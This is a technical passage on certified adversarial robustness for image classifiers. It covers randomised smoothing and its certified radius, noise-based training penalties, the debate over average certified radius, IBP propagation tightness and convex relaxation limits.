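| Warm-up terms | Excess width and ReLU imbalance | Little beyond IBP | No, but added to the IBP loss |

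## Training with noise and certifying by randomised smoothing

IBP and the convex relaxations certify the network itself, so their certificates depend on how well they bound its layers. Randomised smoothing builds a second classifier from the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an input, and certifies that classifier. It requires no bound on the weights and works with networks of any size.

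### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be an ordinary classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs every input value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction of $g$ is constant within an $\ell_2$ radius of

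$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. Earlier work, including *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), had proved smaller radii for the same classifier.

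With two classes the proof is short. An attacker who moves the input by a vector $v$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs with it. All we know about $f$ is that it gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, identifies the base classifier for which the move does the most damage. It is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to $v$. This boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$, and the attacker moves towards it, so the share of label A drops to

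$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The share stays above ½ while $\|v\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which equals $R$ when $p_B = 1 - p_A$. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the share at worst from 0.9 to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it at worst to 0.5.

$R$ is the largest radius that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can certify, because the linear classifier in the proof changes its label just beyond $R$. For any linear base classifier, $R$ is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For example, the point $(0.5, 0)$ is 0.5 from the boundary of the classifier with margin $2x_1$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = \Phi(1) = 0.84$ at that point, so $R = 0.5$. The builds with and without cancellation get the same certificate, since smoothing uses only the labels.

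### Sampling and the failure probability

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. From this count they compute a binomial lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. If the bound exceeds ½, the procedure uses it as $p_A$ in the formula, sets $p_B$ to one minus the bound, and returns a radius. Otherwise it abstains. With the usual $\alpha = 0.001$, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per input, or at most ten on average among 10,000 test images.

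Estimating the class probability from samples makes the certified radius smaller. If 90% of 100 samples agree and $\sigma = 0.5$, the lower confidence limit is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. The same share of 100,000 samples gives a radius of 0.63. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the limit is $0.001^{1/100000} \approx 0.99993$, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many samples would raise this maximum only to about $4.35\sigma$.

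Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ also weakens the certificate when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can certify an input even if $p_A$ is below ½. With $p_A = 0.45$, $p_B = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.18, while the simplified procedure would abstain.

Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at the ImageNet rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities directly and calibrates its radii once on held-out data. Guarantees from such calibration normally hold on average over inputs like the calibration data, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input. Prediction without a certificate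 needs far fewer samples. Using 100 samples per ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images, a share that fell to 1% with 10,000 samples.

### Noise as a curvature penalty

The radius is large only if the base classifier recognises noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore train it on them, minimising the expected loss $\mathbb E_\delta[L(x + \delta, y)]$. To see what this does to the network, expand the loss around the clean input:

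$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla L + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages out. Its components are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so only the diagonal of $H$ survives in the last term:

$$\mathbb E_\delta[L(x + \delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H).$$

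This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty with coefficient $\sigma^2$. The penalty measures curvature. Unlike the penalty in an upper-bound loss, it can be negative where the loss curves downwards.

For a two-class ReLU network, away from the points where a ReLU switches, the trace is $q(1-q)\|\nabla m\|_2^2$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. For the margin $2x_1$ at a clean margin of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.098, and the exact rise in expected loss is 0.094. At a margin of 5 the penalty falls to 0.003, and the worst-case penalty also fades on such confident, correct predictions. But the noise penalty is also 0.003 at a margin of −5, where the worst-case penalty is close to its maximum. The loss is nearly linear there, and random noise lowers it as often as it raises it, while an attacker always moves in the direction that raises it.

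Bishop connected noise with regularisation in 1995, in *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*, a paper that *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) cites. Tikhonov regularisation, in this setting, penalises the squared slope of the network's output. For the squared error $\tfrac12(f - t)^2$ between an output $f$ and a target $t$,

$$\text{tr}(H) = \|\nabla f\|_2^2 + (f - t)\,\nabla^2 f,$$

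where $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$. If the output at each input equals the average target there, the second term averages to zero and leaves the squared slope. The equivalence therefore requires small noise with mean zero, uncorrelated across the inputs, and a network close to the minimum of the ordinary loss. With the cross-entropy the argument is the same, provided that the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

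The noise in randomised smoothing is much larger than the perturbations it certifies against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 28$, while the largest radius it can certify is 1.9. Cohen and colleagues note that at such noise levels the distributions of natural and noisy images hardly overlap. A network's curvature near the clean image can be quite different from its curvature where the noisy copies lie, so the Hessian at the clean image may be a poor guide to the loss that training minimises.

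A small expected loss also guarantees a certified radius, and this holds at any noise level. The loss is at least $\log 2$ wherever the base classifier is wrong, so the classifier misclassifies at most a fraction $\mathbb E_\delta[L]/\log 2$ of the noisy copies. An expected loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees $p_A \ge 0.856$, which gives a radius of at least 0.53 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Methods with an explicit penalty

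Stability training, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* introduced for smoothing, keeps the ordinary loss at the clean input and penalises disagreement between the clean and the noisy prediction. Writing $F(x)$ for the vector of predicted probabilities and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy, the loss is

$$\ell(F(x), y) + \lambda\, \ell\big(F(x), F(x + \delta)\big).$$

The paper reports that this generally works better than plain noise training. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, object that it forces the network to fit the clean image as well as the noisy ones, although the smoothed classifier needs only the noisy ones. They start from the noise loss and penalise disagreement among noisy copies:

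$$\mathbb E_\delta\big[\ell(F(x + \delta), y) + \lambda\, \ell(F(x + \delta), \bar F(x))\big],$$

where $\bar F(x)$ is the average prediction over the noise and serves as the target. Suppose that two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, and the penalty is 0.73. If both gave 0.7, it would be 0.61, and if both gave 0.9, it would be 0.33. So the penalty favours confidence as well as agreement. Two noisy copies per image are enough in practice. Jeong and Shin report significantly better robustness than with stability training.

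MACER, the method of Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, puts the radius itself into the loss. An input counts as an error at radius $\epsilon$ either because $g$ misclassifies it or because $g$ is right but its radius is too small. Cross-entropy covers the first kind of error. For the second, MACER adds

$$\lambda \max(\epsilon + \tilde\epsilon - R,\; 0)$$

on correctly classified inputs, where $\tilde\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The term is at least 1 whenever $R < \epsilon$, as long as $\lambda \ge 1/\tilde\epsilon$, so it bounds the error it replaces. A count of labels has no useful gradient, so Zhai and colleagues compute $R$ in training from average predicted probabilities instead.

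SmoothAdv is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, search the ball for the input $x'$ with the highest value of $-\log \mathbb E_\delta[F_y(x' + \delta)]$, then train on noisy copies of it. The order of taking the logarithm and averaging matters. If two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss of the average probability is 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20, most of it from the second copy. Cohen and colleagues had found attacks on the average of the losses ineffective.

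*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these methods with plain noise training on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy at several $\ell_2$ radii for $\sigma = 0.5$ and the average certified radius, which counts the radius of misclassified inputs as zero.

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
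|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |

Every penalty lowers clean accuracy by three to five points, barely changes certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, and raises it by ten points or more at 1.0, as one would expect from a stronger regulariser.

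Salman and colleagues had reported larger gains. With the best settings at each radius, they raised certified accuracy from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25 and from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5. A weak baseline may explain part of this, since Sun and colleagues reached 66.7% and 50.0% at those radii using plain noise training with four noisy copies per image.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Zhai and colleagues report that MACER took 39% less training time than adversarial training on ImageNet. However, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER needs more than ten times as much computation as training without the penalty, for an average radius 10–20% larger. Jeong and Shin trained one of their CIFAR-10 models 2.7 times faster than competing methods, with better robustness. The penalties can also be combined, and adding consistency to SmoothAdv raised its average radius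 from 0.785 to 0.799.

### Where the common framework strains

In IBP training, the penalty and the certificate come from the same kind of bound, and training makes that bound tighter. In smoothing they are separate, because the penalty shapes the base network and the certificate comes from counting labels at test time. The theorem behind the certificate holds for any function $f$, trained or not.

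Randomised smoothing doesn't require training the classifier for robustness. Denoised smoothing first removes the noise with a separate model, often a diffusion model, and then applies an ordinary classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe this approach as achieving the best results with off-the-shelf components. The certificates are still valid even though the classifier's loss has no robustness penalty ($\lambda = 0$).

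Smoothing may be better compared with networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction. Salman and colleagues proved the radius formula a second way, by showing that for any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, the smoothed quantity $\Phi^{-1}(\mathbb E_\delta[h(x + \delta)])$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. Averaging over noise imposes this limit whatever the weights are. The loss of accuracy from smoothing is then mostly due to the noise, and training can reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

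Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence that this is an advantage. They compared smoothing with a scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method, using the same small residual network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, though its certificates hold only with high probability. They attribute the difference to over-regularisation in Wong and Kolter's method, because training on the convex bound tends to set many filters and weights to exactly zero.

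Because the penalty and the certificate are separate, the noise level used in training need not match the one used for certification. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 1$ and certified it with $\sigma = 0.8$. Compared with using $\sigma = 1$ for both, this raised clean accuracy from 45.9% to 47.0% and the average certified radius from 0.492 to 0.531. With the consistency penalty, certifying at a slightly higher $\sigma$ than in training raised the average radius from 0.545 to 0.584 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

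### The noise level and the dimension

The choice of $\sigma$ fixes most of the trade-off. These are the certified accuracies that Sun, Mao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with plain noise training:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

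The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$. Certifying large radii therefore requires a lot of noise, which hides the content of the image.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* lets $\sigma$ vary between inputs. The certificate is valid if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified ball, so the method uses one smoothed network to choose $\sigma$ and certify that it stays constant, and another to classify. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their failure probabilities add. Inference takes about 60% more computation. At radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise.

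For norms other than $\ell_2$ there is a more basic obstacle. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that no choice of noise distribution helps much in high dimensions. A method that uses only the label probabilities under noise cannot reach non-trivial certified accuracy at $\ell_p$ radii beyond the order of

$$\min\big(1,\; d^{\,1/p - 1/2}\big),$$

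where $d$ is the number of input values. For $p = 2$ or below this is a constant. For the max norm it is $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, leaving out constant factors. Plain Gaussian smoothing already achieves this order. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.64 contains a max-norm ball of radius $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or 2.9/255, so the $\ell_2$ certificate covers that ball too.

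Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which may offset part of the loss for photographs. Another way around the limit is to use more information than the labels the base network predicts. Delattre, for instance, studies smoothing for base networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, which requires a bound on the weights that smoothing alone does not need.

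### The dispute over average certified radius

Zhai and colleagues introduced the average certified radius to compare smoothed classifiers with a single number, and it became common. Sun, Mao and colleagues found that seven of 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 claimed the best results based on this average, although their methods were not better at every radius.

They argue that the field should stop using it. Their simplest example has two classes of equal size and $\sigma = 1$. One classifier always gives the same label, so it is right on half the inputs, with $p_A = 1$. The other is right on every input, with $p_A = 0.9$.

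| Samples per input | Constant classifier | $p_A = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the constant classifier always ranks first. With enough samples, its average radius can be made arbitrarily large.

The cause is that $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes very steep near 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about $0.7\sigma$ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Inputs with $p_A$ below ½ contribute nothing, so small improvements on them don't count. MACER's penalty has the same bias because it acts only on inputs that the classifier already gets right.

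Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias could explain published progress by changing plain noise training to favour easy inputs. They discarded training images with low $p_A$, sampled images with large radii more often, and searched for harmful noise on the easy ones. This modified training gave the highest average radius at each noise level in their CIFAR-10 comparison. At $\sigma = 1$, the average radius was 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method, but clean accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 51.5% for plain noise training.

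Nandi and colleagues had argued for the metric a year earlier. They say that the average reflects accuracy as well as robustness because misclassified inputs count as zero. They also recommend comparing methods at equal clean accuracy, which would exclude the constant classifier from the example above. Even between equally accurate classifiers, however, the metric would still be biased towards easy inputs.

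Sun and colleagues suggest reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels or the whole distribution of $p_A$. They concede that the field has made real progress, because existing methods certify more images at large radii. Later papers still use the average certified radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports it alongside certified accuracy at fixed radii, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how both quantities depend on the number of samples.

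## Theorems on when bounds are tight and what that costs

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without bounding its layers. For methods that do bound the layers, how tight the bound is depends on the weights, so interval bound propagation (IBP) can be exact for one network and loose for another that computes the same function. Some theorems give conditions on the weights under which a bound is exact, while others show that certain functions have no network for which a given bound is exact.

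### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied deep linear networks, which stack linear layers without ReLUs between them. Such a network computes a linear function, so its exact output bounds have a simple formula. IBP still bounds it one layer at a time and loses precision, as it would in a ReLU network.

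Let the layers have weights $W_1, \dots, W_L$, and let every input vary by up to $\epsilon$. The smallest box that contains all the outputs and the IBP box have the same centre, the ordinary output. Their radii are

$$r_{\text{exact}} = |W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry.

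If the outputs are the margins, each lower limit of the smallest box is a value that the corresponding margin takes somewhere in the ball, so the network is robust exactly when all of these limits are positive. If the IBP box equals the smallest box, IBP can certify every robust input.

Propagation tightness, $\tau$, is the first radius divided by the second, computed separately for each output. In the earlier build of $2x_1$ with cancellation, $|W_2 W_1| = (2, 0)$ and $|W_2|\,|W_1| = (2, 2)$, so the radii are $2\epsilon$ and $4\epsilon$ and $\tau = 0.5$. In the build without cancellation, both vectors are $(2, 0)$, so $\tau = 1$. If the second column of $W_1$ is $(t, -t)$, then $\tau = 1/(1 + t)$ for $t \ge 0$. At $t = 4$, where IBP stops certifying the example input, $\tau$ is 0.2.

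Tightness is different from interval width, which Shi and colleagues penalise during warm-up. Halving every weight makes all the boxes narrower but leaves $\tau$ unchanged, because both radii shrink by the same factor. The slack in the loss depends on both tightness and width, so a network with a low $\tau$ can have little slack if its boxes are narrow.

### The sign condition

In a two-layer linear network, input $j$ reaches output $i$ along one path through each hidden neuron $k$, and the weight of each path is the product of the two weights on it. The true effect of the input on the output is the absolute value of the sum of the path weights, while IBP sums their absolute values. The two agree only if all the non-zero path weights from $j$ to $i$ have the same sign. When this holds for every input and output, Mao and colleagues call the network propagation invariant, and IBP is exact on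 every input box. In the build with cancellation, the two paths from $x_2$ have weights 1 and $-1$, so the condition fails.

Networks with no negative weights always satisfy the condition, but others can too. To see how much it rules out, suppose that none of the weights are zero and pick any hidden neuron $k$. All the paths from $j$ to $i$ have the same sign, so the path through $k$ determines the sign of the corresponding entry in the product matrix:

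$$\text{sign}\,(W_2 W_1)_{ij} = \text{sign}\,(W_2)_{ik} \cdot \text{sign}\,(W_1)_{kj}.$$

The first factor depends only on the output and the second only on the input, so the signs in one row and one column of the product matrix determine all the others. In a $d \times d$ matrix, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$.

The outputs then fall into two groups, and any change to a single input that raises the outputs in one group lowers those in the other. Outputs in the same group can differ only in how strongly they respond to each input. Even the pair of outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ is impossible, because its matrix has three positive entries and one negative. The condition is stricter in deeper networks, because more paths must agree in sign.

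This supports the claim that IBP training reduces accuracy by restricting the weights. If training reduces slack by raising $\tau$, it pushes the network towards weights that meet the sign condition, and many useful combinations of features violate that condition.

However, a network can avoid the restriction in two ways. A network with a single output can compute any linear function without slack, since the theorem doesn't restrict the signs in a single row. A network with several outputs can use its first layer to copy each input to its own hidden neuron, with all other weights in that layer set to zero. Each input then has only one path to each output, so the second layer can have any weights. Copying takes one hidden neuron per input, so a network can avoid the sign restriction by being wider.

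### Tightness before training

With random starting weights, $\tau$ is low. Mao and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network with $n$ hidden neurons and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. IBP adds $n$ absolute values, so its radius grows in proportion to $n$. In the true sum, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the radius grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The ratio of the two expected radii is

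$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 500 hidden neurons, $\tau$ is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide.

Depth makes this much worse. In a network with $L$ layers whose narrowest hidden layer has $n$ neurons, $\tau$ is at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. For six layers of width 500, $\tau$ is below 0.0002.

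The variance of the weights does not appear in these formulas, so no rescaling of the starting weights can raise $\tau$. The starting weights of Shi and colleagues stop the boxes from growing from layer to layer, but the boxes are still far wider than they need to be. Mao and colleagues found that, with these weights, the IBP loss hardly changed as they widened the network, while $\tau$ fell sharply.

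### Training with the IBP penalty

Mao and colleagues also prove that the IBP penalty does not push $\tau$ down, under certain assumptions. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the expected IBP loss of a deep linear network at radius $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, so $R(\epsilon) - R(0)$ is the expected penalty. The theorem states that

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \big(R(\epsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta \tau \big\rangle \le 0.$$

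In other words, a small gradient step that lowers the penalty raises $\tau$ or, to first order, leaves it unchanged.

One assumption is that $\tau$ has the same value for every entry of the product matrix, so $|W_L \cdots W_1| = \tau\, |W_L| \cdots |W_1|$. Another is that changing the weights affects the exact radii much less, in relative terms, than the IBP radii. A ratio of at most $1/(1 + 4M)$ between the two effects is enough, where $M$ is the largest row sum of $|W_L \cdots W_1|$. This bound is one fifth for $M = 1$ and about one fortieth for $M = 10$. The inputs must also lie between $-1$ and $1$.

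These are strong assumptions. The construction of $2x_1$ with cancellation violates the first, because $\tau$ is 1 for the $x_1$ entry and 0 for the $x_2$ entry. Training with the IBP loss still raises $\tau$ in this construction, by shrinking $t$. The theorem also covers only the penalty, while real training minimises the ordinary loss as well, and the gradient of that loss may lower $\tau$.

Measurements also support the conclusion in cases the theorem doesn't cover. In a small ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, $\tau$ was 0.977 after IBP training at 8/255 and 0.007 after adversarial training.

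In the revised version of their paper, Mao and colleagues report formalising all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but whether a given network satisfies those assumptions is an empirical question.

### From linear networks to ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear near any input at which no neuron is exactly at its switching point. Neurons that are on pass their value through, and neurons that are off contribute nothing. Mao and colleagues therefore define local tightness by fixing the on/off pattern at the input, setting the weights into the switched-off neurons to zero, and using the formulas for linear networks.

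Local tightness is exact for balls so small that no neuron switches. For larger balls it is an approximation. Mao and colleagues checked it against an exact solver on small three-layer networks. On MNIST the relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the approximation overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.

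The approximation is this accurate partly because few neurons switch. Mao and colleagues cite a figure of about 1% for the networks and radii common in this literature. Far more neurons switched in the older MNIST networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, so local tightness may be a poor guide there.

The results for random starting weights also apply well to ReLU networks. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, about half the hidden neurons are off, so fewer terms can cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that $\tau$ for such a network is about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$ times its value in the linear network. In simulations, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In larger convolutional networks with ReLUs, $\tau$ also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

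The theorem about training has no counterpart for ReLU networks. The sign condition applies to a ReLU network only locally, to the neurons active at a given input. Different inputs activate different neurons, so the signs can change between inputs, which gives a ReLU network more freedom than a linear one.

### Depth and width

Mao and colleagues tested what the theory implies for choosing an architecture. They trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using IBP at 2/255, and measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images. This measures how well a network can fit the data under the penalty, separately from how well it generalises.

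Accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions and would be expected to fit better. Tightness after training fell quickly up to seven layers and rose beyond that. Mao and colleagues interpret this as regularisation. In their view, deep networks start with a very low $\tau$, so training has to restrict their weights more to make the bounds usable. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes, since very deep networks can be harder to optimise for reasons unrelated to $\tau$.

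By contrast, widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the standard width steadily raised certified accuracy on the training images, with diminishing returns, while $\tau$ gradually fell.

One of their theorems suggests why width helps. Suppose that data with $d$ values per input lie in a $k$-dimensional linear subspace. A linear layer with $k$ neurons can compress them, and a second layer can restore them exactly, but this enlarges a box of radius $\epsilon$ around an input. For a randomly oriented subspace and a large $d$, the smallest box around the restored inputs has a radius of about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}\;\epsilon$, and the IBP box has a radius of about $(2k/\pi)\,\epsilon$. With $k = 100$, these are $8\epsilon$ and $64\epsilon$. A layer that is wide enough to preserve the data may therefore be too narrow to keep the bounds tight, whereas a layer with $d$ neurons can copy the inputs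 and preserve the box.

Widening the network brought only small gains on test images. The table compares a seven-layer network trained with IBP before and after widening, using a complete verifier to compute the certificates. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Widening | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% |
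| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% |

Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their figures show a slight drop for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The largest gain, 1.2 points, came from a method that uses IBP only as a weak regulariser. They point out that gains of this size are comparable to several years of progress in training methods. Later work has mostly kept the seven-layer design. Mao and colleagues, for example, use it for every method in the *CTBENCH* benchmark.

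### Networks that repeat a layer

A recurrent network applies the same kind of update to its internal state at every step of a sequence, so processing a long input is like running a very deep network. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that whether IBP stays useful depends on the signs in the update.

In their example of failure, each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, multiplies its length by 0.85, and adds an input of size at most $\epsilon$. The true state never gets longer than about $4.7\epsilon$, but the IBP box has radius $2.5\,(1.2^t - 1)\,\epsilon$ after $t$ steps, which exceeds $20{,}000\epsilon$ after 50 steps. The rotation has a negative entry, so the effects of older inputs partly cancel, which IBP cannot account for.

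In Mamba, a sequence model, each step multiplies every state value by its own number between 0 and 1. All the effects of an earlier input then have the same sign, so the recurrence itself adds no slack, however long the sequence. Other parts of the network compute the multipliers and the added terms from the input, and bounding those parts with IBP does add slack. Xie and Alanwar found this slack to be large in models with ordinary training.

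### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear relaxations track dependencies that IBP ignores, but their tightness is also limited. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts the existing linear-programming methods into one framework. All of them replace each ReLU separately with a convex set, given lower and upper limits on its input. The smallest such set is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron and the best possible limits on each neuron's input. Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier.

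The dual of the original problem, which contains the true ReLUs instead of triangles, does not give a tighter bound either. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual's best value equals that of the triangle program.

They also measured how far the barrier is from the exact result, which required solving a linear program for every neuron and took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives error rates on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver was limited to an hour per image, and the two figures in its column are the proved lower and upper limits on the error.

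| Training | ε | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Even the best triangle bound is at least 27 points above the true error for the adversarially trained network, but it is under three points above for the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii on ten MNIST images. The smallest adversarial perturbation that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the best certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the bound.

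The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, but training can produce networks for which it hardly matters. Salman and colleagues make this point and give IBP training as an example.

A verifier can also get past the barrier by using more information about each neuron. The network $y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$ computes $\max(x, y)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input lies between $-1$ and 1, and the triangle allows an output of up to $(x - y + 1)/2$. At $x = y = 1$ this gives an upper limit of 1.5 on the maximum, but the true limit is 1. The triangle uses only the difference $x - y$. A relaxation that uses the values of both $x$ and $y$ can add the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most $1 - y$, which lowers the limit to 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this kind and reports that a fast verifier based on them beats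 the best possible triangle method.

### Functions that interval analysis cannot certify

The barrier leaves open whether some other network could compute the same function without slack. For IBP, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that sometimes no such network exists. Their example has three points on a line, with negative labels at $-2$ and 2 and a positive label at 0. Points with different labels are 2 apart, so a classifier such as $1 - |x|$ can be robust at every radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any shape allows IBP to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

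The proof uses the fact that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two different points, some box strictly inside the box spanned by those points has an IBP range that includes that output. In the example, a network that IBP could certify at every radius below 1 would be positive between $-1$ and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output would be zero at both $-1$ and 1. The IBP range for some box strictly between them would then include zero, so IBP could not certify the point at 0 for a radius just large enough to cover that box.

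IBP certifies the point at 0 only for radii below ½ when $|x|$ is built as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Its lower bound is $1 - 2\epsilon$ because the calculation allows both ReLUs to reach their maximum at once.

A deeper network does better. The function

$$\phi(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - 5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.9)\big)$$

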